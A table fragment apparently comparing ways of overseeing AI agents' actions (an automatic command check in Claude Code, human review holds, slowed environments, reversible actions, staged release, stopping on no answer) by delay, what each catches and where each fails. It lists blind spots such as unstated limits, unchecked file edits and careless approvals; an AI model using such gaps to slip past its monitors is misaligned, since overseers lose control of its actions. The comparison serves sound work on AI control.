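| UniIntervene++ | Seconds, mostly early in training | Stalls, straying, some failed grasps | Depends on a program written for the task |
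| Claude Code's automatic check | None until repeated blocks, then no fixed limit | Recognisably dangerous commands | Misses unstated limits and unchecked file edits |
| Holding the action | Minutes to days | Whatever the reviewer recognises | Backlogs, careless approval, stale decisions |
| Slowing the environment | A few seconds more than at full speed | Mistakes visible as they develop | Lessons may not hold at full speed |
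| Reversible actions | Any time before the backup expires | Damage that someone notices later | Effects escape the system |
| Staged release | Hours to days | Common faults | Misses rare faults and faults that users like |
| Stopping when no answer comes | None | Actions already waiting for approval | Stopping is sometimes the more dangerous choice |
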